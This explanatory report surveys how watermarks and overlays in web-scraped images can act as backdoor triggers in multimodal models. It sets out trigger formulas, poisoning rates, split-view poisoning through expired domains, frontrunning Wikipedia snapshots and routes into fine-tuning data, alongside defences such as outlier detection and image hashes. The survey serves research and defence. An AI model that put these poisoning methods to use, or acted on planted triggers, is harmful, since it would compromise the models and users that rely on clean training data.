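# Watermarks and text overlays in web-scraped images as an attack surface for multimodal fine-tuning

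## What watermarks, image–text training and backdoors are

Multimodal AI models, which work with both images and text, learn largely from images that developers collect in bulk from the web. Many of these images carry an overlay, which is text, a logo or a pattern added on top of a finished picture, such as a stock agency's name across the middle or a television channel's logo in the corner. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) annotated 955 random images from CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web image addresses with accompanying text, and found watermarks on 106 of them (about 11%).

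A model trained on images with overlays can learn to associate an overlay with the words that usually accompany it. An attacker can exploit this by publishing images that pair a chosen mark with a chosen phrase and waiting for a developer to collect them. If the model learns the association, it will produce the phrase when given a new picture with the mark. A system's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can influence it, so overlays are part of the attack surface of any model that learns from web images. In fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a task or a style of response, a given number of planted images makes up a larger share of the data.

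### Three things called watermarks

A watermark in the everyday sense is a deliberately visible overlay that asserts an image's ownership or origin. Photographers and agencies usually add either a translucent name over much of the picture or a solid logo in one corner.

An invisible watermark is a signal in an image's pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Google applies to images its AI models generate. One neural network, the encoder, slightly alters the pixels of a finished image. Another, the decoder, later checks for the alteration and can read out a short message. The signal stays in the picture even when a website strips out the file's metadata, the descriptive record attached to it. Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify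 AI-generated content globally* (2026). More than 180 billion images and videos already carry the signal, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Most of the engineering difficulty comes from hiding the signal. Gowal and colleagues point out that if the mark did not have to be invisible, it would be trivial to make one that survives editing and holds a large message.

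Researchers also use "watermark" for a pattern that a dataset's owner plants in some of its images to show later that somebody trained a model on them. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one version, in which the model learns a secret response to the pattern, and the owner then queries the model and applies a statistical test to its answers. Attackers also plant secret responses, but the owner does so for a legitimate purpose. In *HoneyImage*, Zhu, Han and Yang (2025) instead make imperceptible changes to a small number of images that are hard to classify.

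### How CLIP learns from image–text pairs

An image–text pair is one training example, made up of an image and its accompanying text. On the web, that text is often alt text, a short description that a page can include for people who cannot see the image. The text may describe the image well, badly or not at all. Lee and colleagues explain that the curators of CommonPool extracted image addresses and their alt text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The curators published the addresses and text without the images, so anyone who trains on the collection has to download the images again.

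CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from such pairs. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs. They first tried training a model to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching texts to images. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image and its own text get similar vectors. Similarity is measured as cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

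Take a batch of three pairs: a dog on a beach, a red car and a bowl of soup, each with its caption. There are nine ways to combine an image with a text, and three of them are right. Write s(j,k) for the similarity between image j and text k. For the dog photo, image 1, the probability of picking the right caption is

p(1) = exp(s(1,1)/τ) / [exp(s(1,1)/τ) + exp(s(1,2)/τ) + exp(s(1,3)/τ)]

The temperature τ is a positive number, learned in training, that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the dog photo has similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three captions. The exponentials are then about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which makes p(1) about 0.67. The penalty for this image is −log p(1), or 0.41. If training raises the similarity between the photo and its own caption to 0.4, p(1) rises to 0.84 and the penalty drops to 0.17.

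The same calculation runs the other way round, from each text to the three images, and gives a probability q(j) of picking the right image for text j. For a batch of N pairs the contrastive loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the average of all these penalties:

L = −(1/2N) · Σ [log p(j) + log q(j)], summed over j = 1, …, N

With three pairs, the sum has six terms. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion image–text combinations.

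Any feature of an image that helps the model pick out its caption lowers the loss, and that feature can be an overlay rather than the dog or the beach. If the dog photo carries a stock agency's mark and the caption ends with the agency's name, matching the mark to the name helps the model pick out the caption, whatever the photo shows.

### The parts of a vision-language model

CLIP can score how well a text fits an image, but it does not write. A vision-language model does, because it joins an image encoder to a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an influential simple version called LLaVA. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, Z. A projector, in this case a single matrix W, converts them into vectors H of the size that the language model uses for words:

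H = W · Z

The language model then processes these vectors with the user's question and generates an answer piece by piece. The models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) have the same three parts, and their projector is a small two-layer network that the developers call a merger. Qwen3.5 was trained on text, images and video together from the start, and it also has a separate vision encoder, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes.

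A web caption can become a training answer with very little processing. For LLaVA's first round of training, Liu and colleagues took 595,000 image–text pairs, added a request for a brief description to each image, and used the original caption as the correct reply. The model therefore learned to give answers written by whoever captioned the images. For the second round, they used 158,000 examples with answers from a text-only language model, which was given captions and object positions but not the images.

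Developers seldom retrain every part when they fine-tune. A common way to save computing power is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. A neural network consists largely of matrices of numbers, its weights. LoRA leaves an existing matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input v gives

h = W₀v + BAv

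Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as before. A W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, so an adapter's small size is weak evidence that it cannot hold a backdoor.

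Fine-tuning recipes differ in which parts of the model they freeze, meaning that their weights do not change. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of how to select training data, freezes the image encoder and trains the projector and the language model's LoRA adapters. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which starts from Qwen3-VL, freezes both the image encoder and the projector.

| Training recipe | Image encoder | Projector | Language model |
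|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, first round (Liu and colleagues) | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA, second round (Liu and colleagues) | frozen | trained | trained |
| Qwen3-VL, warm-up (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*) | frozen | trained | frozen |
| Qwen3-VL, rest of pre-training (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*) | trained | trained | trained |
| LLaVA fine-tuning (*OnceSelect*) | frozen | trained | LoRA only |
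| Qwen3-VL fine-tuning (*Read Before You Use*) | frozen | frozen | LoRA only |

A frozen encoder limits what poisoned fine-tuning data can do, because the later parts of the model can connect an overlay to an answer only if the encoder's output vectors already contain some trace of the overlay. This may not be much of a limit for a legible name or a familiar logo, since CLIP learns to read text in images during its original training.

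### Poisoned data, triggers and how researchers measure them

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and some changes its answers on a few chosen images. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. These attacks all alter the model during training. An attacker may also be able to fool an unpoisoned model by showing it a picture with misleading words written on it, but this doesn't involve a backdoor. Most published attacks need no access to training. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares 65 works on multimodal language models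 in detail, of which 11 targeted training.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give the usual formula for putting a trigger on an image:

x' = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

Here x is the clean image, Δ is the trigger pattern, x' is the result, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For each pixel, the mask m holds a number that sets how much of the pattern replaces the image. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses the same formula with a "soft" mask, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

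For a translucent watermark, m is a small constant, say 0.2, over the marked area and 0 elsewhere. On a 0–255 brightness scale, a white letter over a pixel of brightness 100 gives 0.2 × 255 + 0.8 × 100 = 131. Over a pixel of brightness 10, the same letter gives 59. Because the photo shows through, the mark leaves different pixel values on every picture, and a model has to learn the mark's shape despite this variation. For an opaque logo, m is 1 in the corner and 0 everywhere else, so x' = Δ inside the logo and x' = x outside it. Before any resizing or compression, the corner is identical in every image. Ordinary watermarks therefore have the same mathematical form as the triggers in backdoor research.

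The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. With M poisoned pairs and N clean ones, it is M / (M + N). Huang and colleagues report that attacks on CLIP can succeed almost every time at a rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs in a dataset of three million, whereas attacks on classifiers trained on labelled images generally need 1% to 10%.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as a probability:

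ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = y*]

In this expression, f is the model, T(x) is a test image with the trigger added, and y* is the target output. If the model produces the target for 930 out of 1,000 images with the trigger, the rate is 93%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model does on clean images and how often it produces the target output when there is no trigger. Vision-language models answer in free text, so researchers also have to decide which answers match the target.

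In a dirty-label backdoor attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on arbitrary images and changes their captions to name the target. In a clean-label attack, the captions stay true. Huang and colleagues explain that, for CLIP, the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already mention the target. If the target is "banana", every stamped image shows a banana. Someone checking the pairs one at a time would find correct captions and a watermark, which is not unusual on a web image.

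NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but are more realistic, since attackers often have no control over labels. Attackers can also lack control over the text paired with web images if a developer recaptions them, replacing the original text with a model-generated caption. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes such a pipeline, but its captioning model also receives the original text, so an outsider's words can still have some influence on the new caption.

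### Why a shortcut and a backdoor are the same kind of association

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, treat a Chinese-language watermark as evidence that a picture shows a carton, although nobody intended to teach them this. Huang and colleagues similarly describe the goal of a backdoor attack as getting a model to learn a "shortcut correlation" between the trigger and a target output. In both cases, a mark and an answer occur together in the training examples. Training adjusts the weights to connect the two because this lowers the loss, and the resulting weights don't show whether a photographer or an attacker was responsible.

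An attacker plants a backdoor, whereas a model learns a shortcut from ordinary data. The attacker chooses both the mark and the output, and has reasons to avoid a common mark. NIST states that a trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise it would degrade the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. A shortcut doesn't have this constraint, so it can form around even the most common stock-photo mark on the web.

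Detection methods may not distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones, which come from the data as collected. Huang and colleagues searched for poisoned image–caption pairs in CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned web images, without adding any poison themselves, and found a natural backdoor. A popular open-source model released by OpenCLIP, a project that publishes CLIP-style models, had already learned it.

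## Three views of how serious the risk is

Published research supports three views of the danger from overlays. Some researchers argue that attackers need only a few images and can easily get them into training sets. Others treat watermarks mainly as a data flaw that harms models even when nobody attacks. A third group argues that planted examples look so unlike ordinary data that developers can remove them with little effort. These groups seldom argue with one another directly, and they often study different models and marks.

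### Attackers have easy access and need few examples

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) argue that CLIP-style models are open to attack because developers train them on image–text pairs scraped from the internet that nobody has reviewed. With a source this open, Carlini and Terzis think at least one contributor is likely to be malicious. Developers do clean the data automatically, for example by removing duplicates, but they designed this cleaning to handle noise, not an opponent who adapts to it.

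The risk depends largely on how many images an attacker needs. Carlini and Terzis accept that nobody could realistically alter a million images, roughly the number that earlier attacks on classifiers would have required for a dataset the size of CLIP's. Even at 0.01%, the rate at which their own backdoors could work, an attacker would have to get 40,000 poisoned pairs into CLIP's dataset of 400 million.

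Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that hundreds of papers assume an attacker can get malicious data into a training set. They showed that this was possible, because they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets by buying lapsed web domains for $60. They also looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack, and found none. This lack of evidence is an important gap in the case for alarm, although a backdoor that has no effect on normal images would be hard to notice.

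In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to fine-tuning. They assume that an attacker uploads image–text pairs to a shared community dataset, which developers don't filter thoroughly because that would take too much computing power. One poisoned image among about 10,000 was enough to make a vision-language model much more likely to follow harmful instructions when a user showed it that image. *CBV* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, who publishes a dataset on a public repository and knows nothing about the models that people will train on it. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of 12 attack methods, describes "a broad and persistent vulnerability" in current vision-language models, but it does not test defences.

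The risk may not shrink as datasets grow, even though ordinary data dilutes the poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise text-only language models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If image–text models behave the same way, an attacker who succeeds with 300 pairs in a dataset of three million would also succeed with 300 pairs in 400 million, where they make up 0.000075% of the data.

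It is not clear that a constant number of poisoned pairs is enough as the dataset grows. When Carlini and Terzis tried to make CLIP misclassify a single chosen picture, three poisoned pairs out of three million worked 40% of the time, but five times as many in a larger dataset, 15 out of 15 million, worked only 20% of the time. The two datasets differ in more than size, so this is only weak evidence against a constant number.

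### Watermarks are a fault in the data

People who see watermarks as a data-quality problem point to what models learn without an attack. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied the watermarks on ImageNet's carton images. The marks name carton factories or their contact people, so Li and colleagues suspect that the association between watermarks and cartons comes from the web itself. Every model they tested became less accurate when they added a similar mark to ordinary test images. They also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a much larger public collection of captioned web images, and concluded that the quality of CLIP's training data matters more than the quantity.

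The problem can also affect people who never use the original images. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found that ImageNet models associate Chinese watermarks with many other classes, including monitors, brooms and aprons. Developers often build new models from these, and the new models can inherit the sensitivity.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, partly blame the way curators select data. They found visible text in about 55% of the images in LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-caption pairs, and the captions often repeat that text. The curators had kept only pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as a good match. Lin and colleagues showed that these scores fall when software erases the text from the image, so the selection favours images with part of their caption printed on them. A model trained on such pairs can learn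 to read the text in an image instead of recognising what the image shows. They conclude that curators urgently need to re-examine this filtering method.

The strongest argument for putting data quality first is probably scale. About 11% of web images have watermarks, by Lee and colleagues' count, which is roughly a thousand times the 0.01% that a CLIP backdoor can require. A developer who removed every planted image and did nothing else would still have nearly all of the watermarks, which would make the model worse for everyone who uses it.

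Some dataset builders already remove watermarked images as part of routine cleaning. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, excludes any image flagged by either of two watermark detectors, 3.36 million in all. Other researchers change the model instead. Bykov and colleagues discard the internal features that respond most strongly to watermarks, while Li and colleagues train with altered images that make several known shortcuts less useful.

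Li and colleagues also warn that correcting one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that any set of corrective edits, such as removing watermarks or replacing backgrounds, covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. A model that can no longer use the watermark may rely on the background instead and still ignore the carton.

These papers cover accuracy and reliability, not attackers. The idea that good curation would also protect against poisoning extends their argument, and none of them tests it.

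### Planted examples stand out

Huang and colleagues argue that the low poisoning rate makes the attack easier to detect. CLIP gives images with the same trigger similar vectors, some distance from those of ordinary images. Because poisoned images are rare, one that appears in a random sample of the data usually has no close neighbours there, so standard outlier detection methods can find it.

This appeals to developers because they don't have to know what the trigger looks like, what output the attacker wants or whether there has been an attack at all. Huang and colleagues report that they can scan a dataset of millions of pairs in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. But the developer first has to train a model on the suspect data, which takes far longer. Filtering reduces accuracy only slightly, since many of the other outliers are junk, such as placeholder pictures with an "image no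 longer available" notice.

If they are right, the small numbers of poisoned images that worry Carlini and Terzis are much less alarming. Poisoning less than 0.01% of the data makes an attack easier to carry out and harder for a person browsing the data to notice, but it also leaves each poisoned image isolated.

There are two main reasons for caution. The method did markedly worse on clean-label attacks, which are the hardest for a human reviewer to spot. Huang and colleagues also tested it on CLIP training rather than the fine-tuning of vision-language models. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on such fine-tuning that remains effective against mainstream defences, although it uses specially optimised patterns.

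### How the views fit together

All three views could be correct. Attackers may be able to publish harmful images easily, models may learn from ordinary watermarks anyway, and developers may be able to detect many of the planted examples. Measures against one problem can also help with another. For example, Huang and colleagues used a security tool to find a natural backdoor in CC3M. It came from a data-quality fault, in which similar birthday-cake pictures appear 798 times with the same caption.

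The views differ on how good a filter has to be. Suppose a developer has three million image–text pairs, 330,000 of them with ordinary watermarks, and an attacker has planted 3,000 more. A filter that catches 90% of both groups leaves 33,000 ordinary watermarked images, which is a large improvement in data quality. It also leaves 300 planted ones, or about 0.01% of the dataset, which can be enough for a backdoor.

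The second and third arguments also conflict somewhat, because outlier detection relies on poisoned images being rare, and watermarks are common. An image with a planted copy of a well-known stock agency's mark might resemble many clean images. Those clean images could also weaken the attack, though, since most of them pair the mark with other captions.

### Which evidence concerns real watermarks

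Most of the evidence about real watermarks comes from work without an attacker, while the attack experiments use artificial patterns or whole pictures.

| Source | Mark or trigger | Did researchers plant it in training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Real watermarks in ImageNet, with an imitation added to test images | No |
| Bykov and colleagues | Real watermarks in ImageNet, with random characters added to test images | No |
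| Lin and colleagues | Text of all kinds visible in web images | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Real watermarks on web images, which they counted and tried to detect | No |
| Carlini and Terzis | Small checkerboard patch | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Patches, a blended cartoon picture, photo filters and distortions | Yes, apart from the birthday cakes |
| Tao and colleagues | A specific whole image, with no overlay | Yes |
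| *BackdoorVLM* | Patches, a blended cartoon picture, wave patterns, whole images and trigger words | Yes |

None of the attack experiments in the table uses a watermark that is already common on the web. The nearest equivalent is the blended cartoon, a picture of Hello Kitty that *BackdoorVLM* lays over the whole image at 20% opacity. It looks like a translucent watermark, and it worked much better than a small patch at the same poisoning rate. But that overlay would rarely have appeared on ordinary photographs in a model's training data, so the result doesn't show how well a familiar watermark would work.

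### The questions that divide them

One disagreement is over who can place images and how much of each training example they control. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can change the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the published dataset. An attacker who uploads a complete fine-tuning dataset controls both, but has to persuade developers to use it. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of attacks less for fine-tuning data than for web data.

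The risk also depends on what models learn without an attack. Li and colleagues found that models responded to a watermark even when its wording differed from that in the training images. If a model mainly responds to the presence of any mark, an attacker may struggle to tie an output to one particular mark. If it can distinguish between marks, a specific trigger is more plausible, and the model may already have learned associations that an attacker could exploit without planting anything in the training data.

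Estimates of how few poisoned examples an attack needs are hard to compare. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao and colleagues got a result with one poisoned image, but the model only had to recognise that same image again. An overlay has to work on pictures the model has never seen. In *BackdoorVLM*, small patches mostly failed with about 200 poisoned examples added to 20,000 clean ones. The case that small corner logos are a security risk is therefore weaker than the one-image result suggests.

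The three views depend most on whether a common mark can work as a trigger, which is also the question with the least direct evidence. If common marks make poor triggers, attackers will have to use unusual ones, which outlier detection is more likely to find. If common marks work well, the planted ones would be hard to distinguish from the many harmless watermarks.

Finally, researchers disagree about what developers can check. Developers could look for the overlay itself, but detectors are unreliable. Lee and colleagues tried four on web images, and even with the most accurate, half of the images it flagged had no watermark and it missed about 40% of the real ones. Developers could instead look for signs of poison, as Huang and colleagues do, which avoids deciding which marks are suspicious. They could also check where the images came from. Carlini and colleagues recommend that curators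 publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would expose an image swapped after the curator collected it, but not one that was malicious from the start.

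## How overlaid images get into training sets

Before a model trains on a web image, someone publishes it, a crawler archives the page, curators add the image's address to a list, and developers use the list to download the image, sometimes years later. An outsider can interfere at more than one of these steps. CommonPool, the collection in which Lee and colleagues counted watermarks, is a useful example because its curators documented every step.

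### From a web page to a training batch

Suppose a stock agency called Northlight puts its name across the middle of a lighthouse photo and publishes the photo online with the alt text "Lighthouse at dusk, Northlight". Common Crawl archives the web page, including the photo's URL and alt text.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe in *DataComp* how they built CommonPool from this archive. They extracted image addresses and their alt text from every Common Crawl release from 2014 to November 2022, then removed duplicate pairs, which left about 88 billion. At this stage they compared only the addresses and the text, so two copies of the lighthouse photo at different addresses would both have stayed in.

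The image and the text in a pair can come from different people, since a page can display a picture stored on someone else's server. The page's author writes the alt text, while whoever runs the server decides what the image's address returns. Lee and colleagues note that CommonPool records the image's address but not the page's, which makes it hard to find out who published the pair. Among images from the 50 most common domains, 27% came from content delivery networks, which store and send files for other websites.

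Gadre and colleagues then tried to download about 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion. They removed pairs with offensive text or sexually explicit pictures, and near-copies of images in their planned tests, but did not check for watermarks. Their duplicate detector could recognise a test image even under an overlay, but they used it only to keep test images out of the training data.

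| Step | Pairs left (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Extract addresses and alt text | 88 billion |
| Try to download a portion of the images | 40 billion |
| Keep successful downloads | 16.8 billion |
| Remove offensive text and explicit images | 13.6 billion |
| Remove near-copies of test images | 13.1 billion |
| Choose pairs at random for release | 12.8 billion |
| Optional: keep the 30% with the best image–text match | 3.8 billion |
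| Optional: also require a resemblance to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion |

Carlini and colleagues give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the usual reasons why curators release only a list of image URLs, as CommonPool's curators did. Each developer therefore has to request the lighthouse photo from Northlight's server again.

Northlight may not want this, but it would have trouble preventing it. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the automated visitors it wants to exclude. Among CommonPool images from sites whose file mentions Common Crawl's crawler, Lee and colleagues found that 89% came from sites that now exclude it completely. They suspect that many owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. The image addresses stay in CommonPool anyway, and Carlini and colleagues note that the tools for downloading these datasets ignore robots.txt. The most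 popular tool, img2dataset, identifies itself to websites as an ordinary Firefox browser.

Developers usually discard most of the pool before training, often by keeping only the pairs with high CLIP scores, as LAION's curators did. A CLIP model that Gadre and colleagues trained on the entire pool classified 72.3% of ImageNet test images correctly. Training on only the best-matching 30% of pairs raised accuracy to 76.4%, and adding the ImageNet-resemblance filter raised it to 79.2%.

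Northlight's watermark probably helps the lighthouse photo pass this filter, because the agency's name appears in both the picture and the text. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP scores are higher for pairs with that kind of overlap. An attacker who gave the photo an unrelated caption, such as "a bowl of soup", would risk a low score. A clean-label pair, in which the caption is true, should pass as easily as a benign pair.

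Filtering also makes a planted pair more influential if it survives, because the pair is repeated more often in training. Gadre and colleagues fixed training at 12.8 billion examples regardless of dataset size, so a model trains on each pair once if it uses the whole pool, but about nine times if it uses only the 1.4 billion filtered pairs.

Finally, the download tool shrinks any large picture to 512 pixels on its longer side, and training then uses a resolution of 224 pixels. If Northlight's name covers half the width of a square photo, it ends up 112 pixels wide and is probably still legible. A corner logo a twentieth of the width ends up about 11 pixels wide, too small for most lettering. The lighthouse photo then joins a batch with thousands of other pairs, and the model trains on it, including whatever is left of the mark.

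### How common watermarks are

Lee and colleagues labelled 955 CommonPool images and found watermarks on 106 of them, or 11%. The standard error is √(0.111 × 0.889 / 955), about 1 percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval is 9% to 13%. For the full 12.8 billion pairs, that means between 1.2 and 1.7 billion watermarked images.

They also labelled 1,308 random images from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion image-text pairs, and found watermarks on 176 of them (13.5%). The same calculation gives an interval of about 12% to 15%. This figure is higher than CommonPool's, but the two intervals overlap and the difference could easily be chance. A real difference would fit the idea that filtering by CLIP score favours images with words on them, since LAION's curators had already filtered their data this way and CommonPool's had not.

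Few of the marks seem to be formal copyright notices. Lee and colleagues ran text-recognition software on 4.8 million CommonPool images with English captions and found a notice such as "©" in only 0.09% of them. The software will have missed some, but the gap between 0.09% and 11% is large enough to suggest that most watermarks are names, web addresses or logos. Searching for standard copyright wording would therefore probably miss most watermarked images.

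These percentages don't include other overlays, such as captions and television channel logos. They also describe very large general collections. A fine-tuning set of museum photographs might have almost no watermarks, while one made from online shop listings might have far more than 13%.

### Why a list of addresses is weak

The images behind the published list change over time, although the list itself stays the same. Lee and colleagues found that only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest version of CommonPool were still available. The next size up had also lost about 23% of its images. A developer who downloads CommonPool now gets a different dataset from the one Gadre and colleagues checked.

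An address that still works may also return a different picture. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for CC3M and downloaded the dataset again in 2023, five years after its release. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but 1.1 million were identical to the originals. In LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION collection, 183 million of 408 million images had changed at least slightly within about nine months.

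Most of these changes are probably harmless. Websites recompress their images, crop them or replace them with larger versions. A website could also add its logo to all its old photos, which would turn clean training pairs into watermarked ones without any attack. A developer who discarded every altered image would lose much of the dataset.

CommonPool's curators publish a CLIP score for each image-text pair so that developers can choose a subset before downloading. If somebody replaces an image after the curators scored it, the listed score still describes the old image. A developer who relies on the listed score and doesn't score the downloaded image would let the replacement into the training set.

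### Changing what an old address returns

Carlini and colleagues describe two attacks that exploit the delay between collection and training. They call the first split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address. It works because if a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and decide what every address on it returns.

Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.04% of those in CC3M, which is enough to matter. New datasets have them too. COYO-700M, another large image–text collection, took almost a year to gather, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains that hosted 0.1% of its images.

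Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M in 2023. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so Carlini and colleagues measured how often such downloads happen. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests they received. To avoid counting search engines and other crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. CC3M alone had at least 29 a month. They returned an error message to every visitor, so nobody received a poisoned image.

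The buyer of a domain can't edit the captions but can choose domains whose captions contain a useful word. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on an altered private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions containing the word and replaced all their images with the same unrelated picture. The model then mislabeled that picture for six of the ten words. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat ten harmless pictures as sexually explicit, and succeeded with nine.

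Each set of 1,000 images was just 0.00025% of the data. But as in *ImgTrojan*, the model only had to misread one particular picture from its training data, so the test doesn't show whether an overlay would work on new photos.

### Editing a page just before a snapshot

The second attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, targets content that an attacker can change only briefly. Their main example is Wikipedia. Volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly, but many AI datasets use snapshots that Wikipedia produces on a regular schedule. If a harmful edit is live when Wikipedia copies the page, it stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

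Carlini and colleagues estimated from past snapshots and edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. The median for other languages was 8.2%. Real attackers would probably manage much less, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks accounts that cause trouble.

Frontrunning is a less obvious threat for overlays than split-view poisoning. The estimate by Carlini and colleagues covers edits to Wikipedia articles, which would mainly harm language models trained on the text. Some image–text datasets include many pictures from Wikipedia, but Carlini and colleagues did not estimate how many of those pictures an attacker could replace in time.

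### What dataset publishers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers before releasing their results. CC3M, CC12M and four LAION datasets have since added the image hashes the researchers recommended. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks the hashes automatically. CommonPool, which appeared a few months after their paper, has included hashes from the start.

Three large datasets released after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper still had no hashes. LAION-400M's publishers made the hash check optional because, in the paper's words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". A strict check would discard nearly two-thirds of CC3M's original images.

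Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or delay releasing each snapshot until volunteers had time to correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that they adopted either measure.

### How poisoned images enter fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than CommonPool, but many start with the same web images. Liu and colleagues took the image-text pairs for LLaVA's first round of training from CC3M. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest LAION datasets in full and more often use smaller subsets that other researchers have extracted. If the creators of a subset distribute image files rather than links, nobody can swap the images later. But any image that an attacker swapped before the creators copied it stays in the subset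 permanently.

Public instruction sets, which are shared collections of images with questions and model answers, are a more direct route. Tao and colleagues assume a similar one in *ImgTrojan*. Whoever compiles an instruction set can pair an overlay with any response, but a popular dataset has more users who might notice something odd.

Companies that offer vision-language models often get additional fine-tuning data from web crawling or outside labelling firms, according to *ProjLens* (2026), a study of how backdoors work inside these models. Unlike someone who buys an expired domain, a dishonest labeller can usually write the answers but has to work with the images the client supplies. This makes it harder to introduce a new mark, although the images may already contain many.

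The attack depends partly on how much data one outsider can supply. *ProjLens* describes an attacker who alters a minimal number of examples, but its experiments use one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Nobody could supply that share of a web-scale collection. A fine-tuning set with 20,000 clean examples would need only 2,000 poisoned ones, which one labelling firm or contributed dataset could plausibly provide.

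Some AI companies also let customers upload their own examples and pay for a fine-tuned model. A customer who wants a backdoor can write it directly into the data, and the company may struggle to tell an odd answer from a legitimate house style. This endangers people who later use the model without knowing how the customer trained it. An honest customer can also upload poisoned data by accident. For example, an online marketplace might fine-tune a model on its sellers' photos and product descriptions. Every seller can choose both the picture and the text, and many routinely put a shop logo on their pictures.

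| Who supplies the data | Control over the image | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of an expired domain | Yes | No, the captions are already in the list |
| Author of a new web page | Yes | Yes, unless the developer recaptions it |
| Compiler of a public instruction set | Yes | Yes |
| Outside labeller | Usually no | Yes |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes |

A developer can also end up with a backdoor without handling the poisoned images. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft security report, describes how attackers can use poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints to make AI coding agents run malicious code. Checkpoints are saved copies of a model's weights, which other developers can download and train further. The report covers post-training, the stages after a model's initial large-scale training, including fine-tuning.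 It deals with software agents, not image models, but vision-language developers also build on downloaded datasets and checkpoints. Inspecting every image in a new fine-tuning set would not reveal what a checkpoint had already learned from someone else's data.

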